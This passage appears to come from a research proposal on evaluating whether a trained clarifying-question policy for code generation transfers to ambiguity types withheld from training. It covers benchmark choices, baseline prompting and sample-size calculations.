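Testing a model on a kind of problem withheld from training shows transfer only if that kind differs from the ones it trained on. In *ClarifyCoder*'s formal definitions, every incomplete problem is also ambiguous, and its instructions for creating ambiguous problems allowed Gemini to leave out key details. Withholding the "incomplete" problems would therefore leave many similar ones among the "ambiguous" problems. In ClarEval, missing goals and missing constraints are both deletions, so withholding vague terms would give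 the hardest test. Contradictions would differ even more, but ClarEval has none, so they would have to come from a benchmark such as HumanEvalComm.

The CAPA benchmark from *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) is another possible source of tasks. It has six kinds of coding ambiguity and 600 sessions with executable code. The sessions are grouped by user to test whether an assistant can learn what a particular person habitually leaves unclear and so ask less in later sessions. This is transfer from one conversation with a user to the next, rather than to new kinds of programming task.

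The training and test sets should also include the 750 original problems as clear tasks, so that a policy can't appear to transfer by asking about everything. CollabLLM's results on Abg-CoQA show why the ask rates on clear and unclear requests should be reported together, and why an overall score should use a realistic mix of both kinds of request.

The trained policy should write only the questions, while a second, unchanging model writes every program from the request and the answers, so that the effect of better questions can be separated from that of better programming. CLARITI used this arrangement for repairs. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) used it for agents that operate tools, pairing one trained question-writer with five different agents. The question-writer raised success by 5.4% compared with no clarification on airline tasks, a subject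 absent from its training. The more capable agents gained more, so the model that writes the programs must be good enough to use the answers.

For a fair comparison with prompting, the untrained question-writer should receive a good prompt, chosen on separate problems, and the same limit on questions. When *ClarifyCoder* tried prompts with one to five examples on DeepSeek Coder, the ask rate began to fall at three examples, and an instruction to reason step by step worked better than any number of examples. A single arbitrary prompt could therefore make training look better than it is. One version of the prompt should describe the withheld kind of ambiguity, since a developer who knows about a new problem can add a sentence to a prompt much more easily than retrain a model.

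If a trained policy asks more often about vague terms in new kinds of task, but also about clear requests, it has mainly learned to ask more questions. If it asks about the right tasks but the programs don't improve, it can detect when clarification is needed but not choose useful questions. If it outperforms the untrained model, but not the same model prompted to ask questions, the training has transferred but wasn't worth doing.

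### How many tasks the test needs

A change in ask rate is easy to detect. With independent groups, about 25 ambiguous questions per model would usually reveal a difference as large as the one between Llama and CollabLLM on Abg-CoQA. Improvements in the final programs tend to be much smaller, so detecting them takes far more tasks.

Suppose the prompted model leads to correct programs on 40% of tasks and the trained policy on 45%. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power of the test) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each model attempts a separate set of tasks, the number needed per model is

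n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

In the formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. By the same formula, detecting PPP's rise from 29% to 36% on full repairs would take about 700 issues per group, but the actual test had 100 issues.

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce the number considerably. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to decide which is better, and they no longer add noise to the comparison. What matters is s, the share of tasks that exactly one of the two solves:

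n ≈ [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − 0.05²)]² / 0.05²

| Share of tasks that only one model solves | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 49% (results unrelated) | about 1,540 |
| 30% | about 940 |
| 20% | about 630 |
| 10% | about 310 |

For example, if s, the share of tasks on which exactly one model succeeds, is 20%, the trained policy would succeed alone on 12.5% of tasks and the prompted model alone on 7.5%. Comparing the models on the same tasks helps because some problems are easy for both and others are too hard for both. Using the same program-writing model for both should make their results even more similar, since only the questions differ.

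These numbers apply to each withheld kind separately. ClarifyCodeBench is too small, with 419 tasks spread over ten kinds. ClarEval has 750 tasks of each kind, but keeping half the problems for training would leave only 375 for testing. A researcher could instead divide the problems into three groups, train on two and test on the third, and repeat this until each group has been tested. All 750 tasks would then count, which is enough if the tasks that only one model solves make up no more than about 24% of the total.

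This rotation requires twelve training runs, three for each of the four policies. The repetition is also useful because two PPO-Lagrangian runs with identical settings differed by up to 3.6 points, almost as much as the effect the experiment is meant to detect. One of those runs took 22 processor-hours, so twelve would take about 264, or roughly $530 at $2 per hour, before fees for the simulated user.
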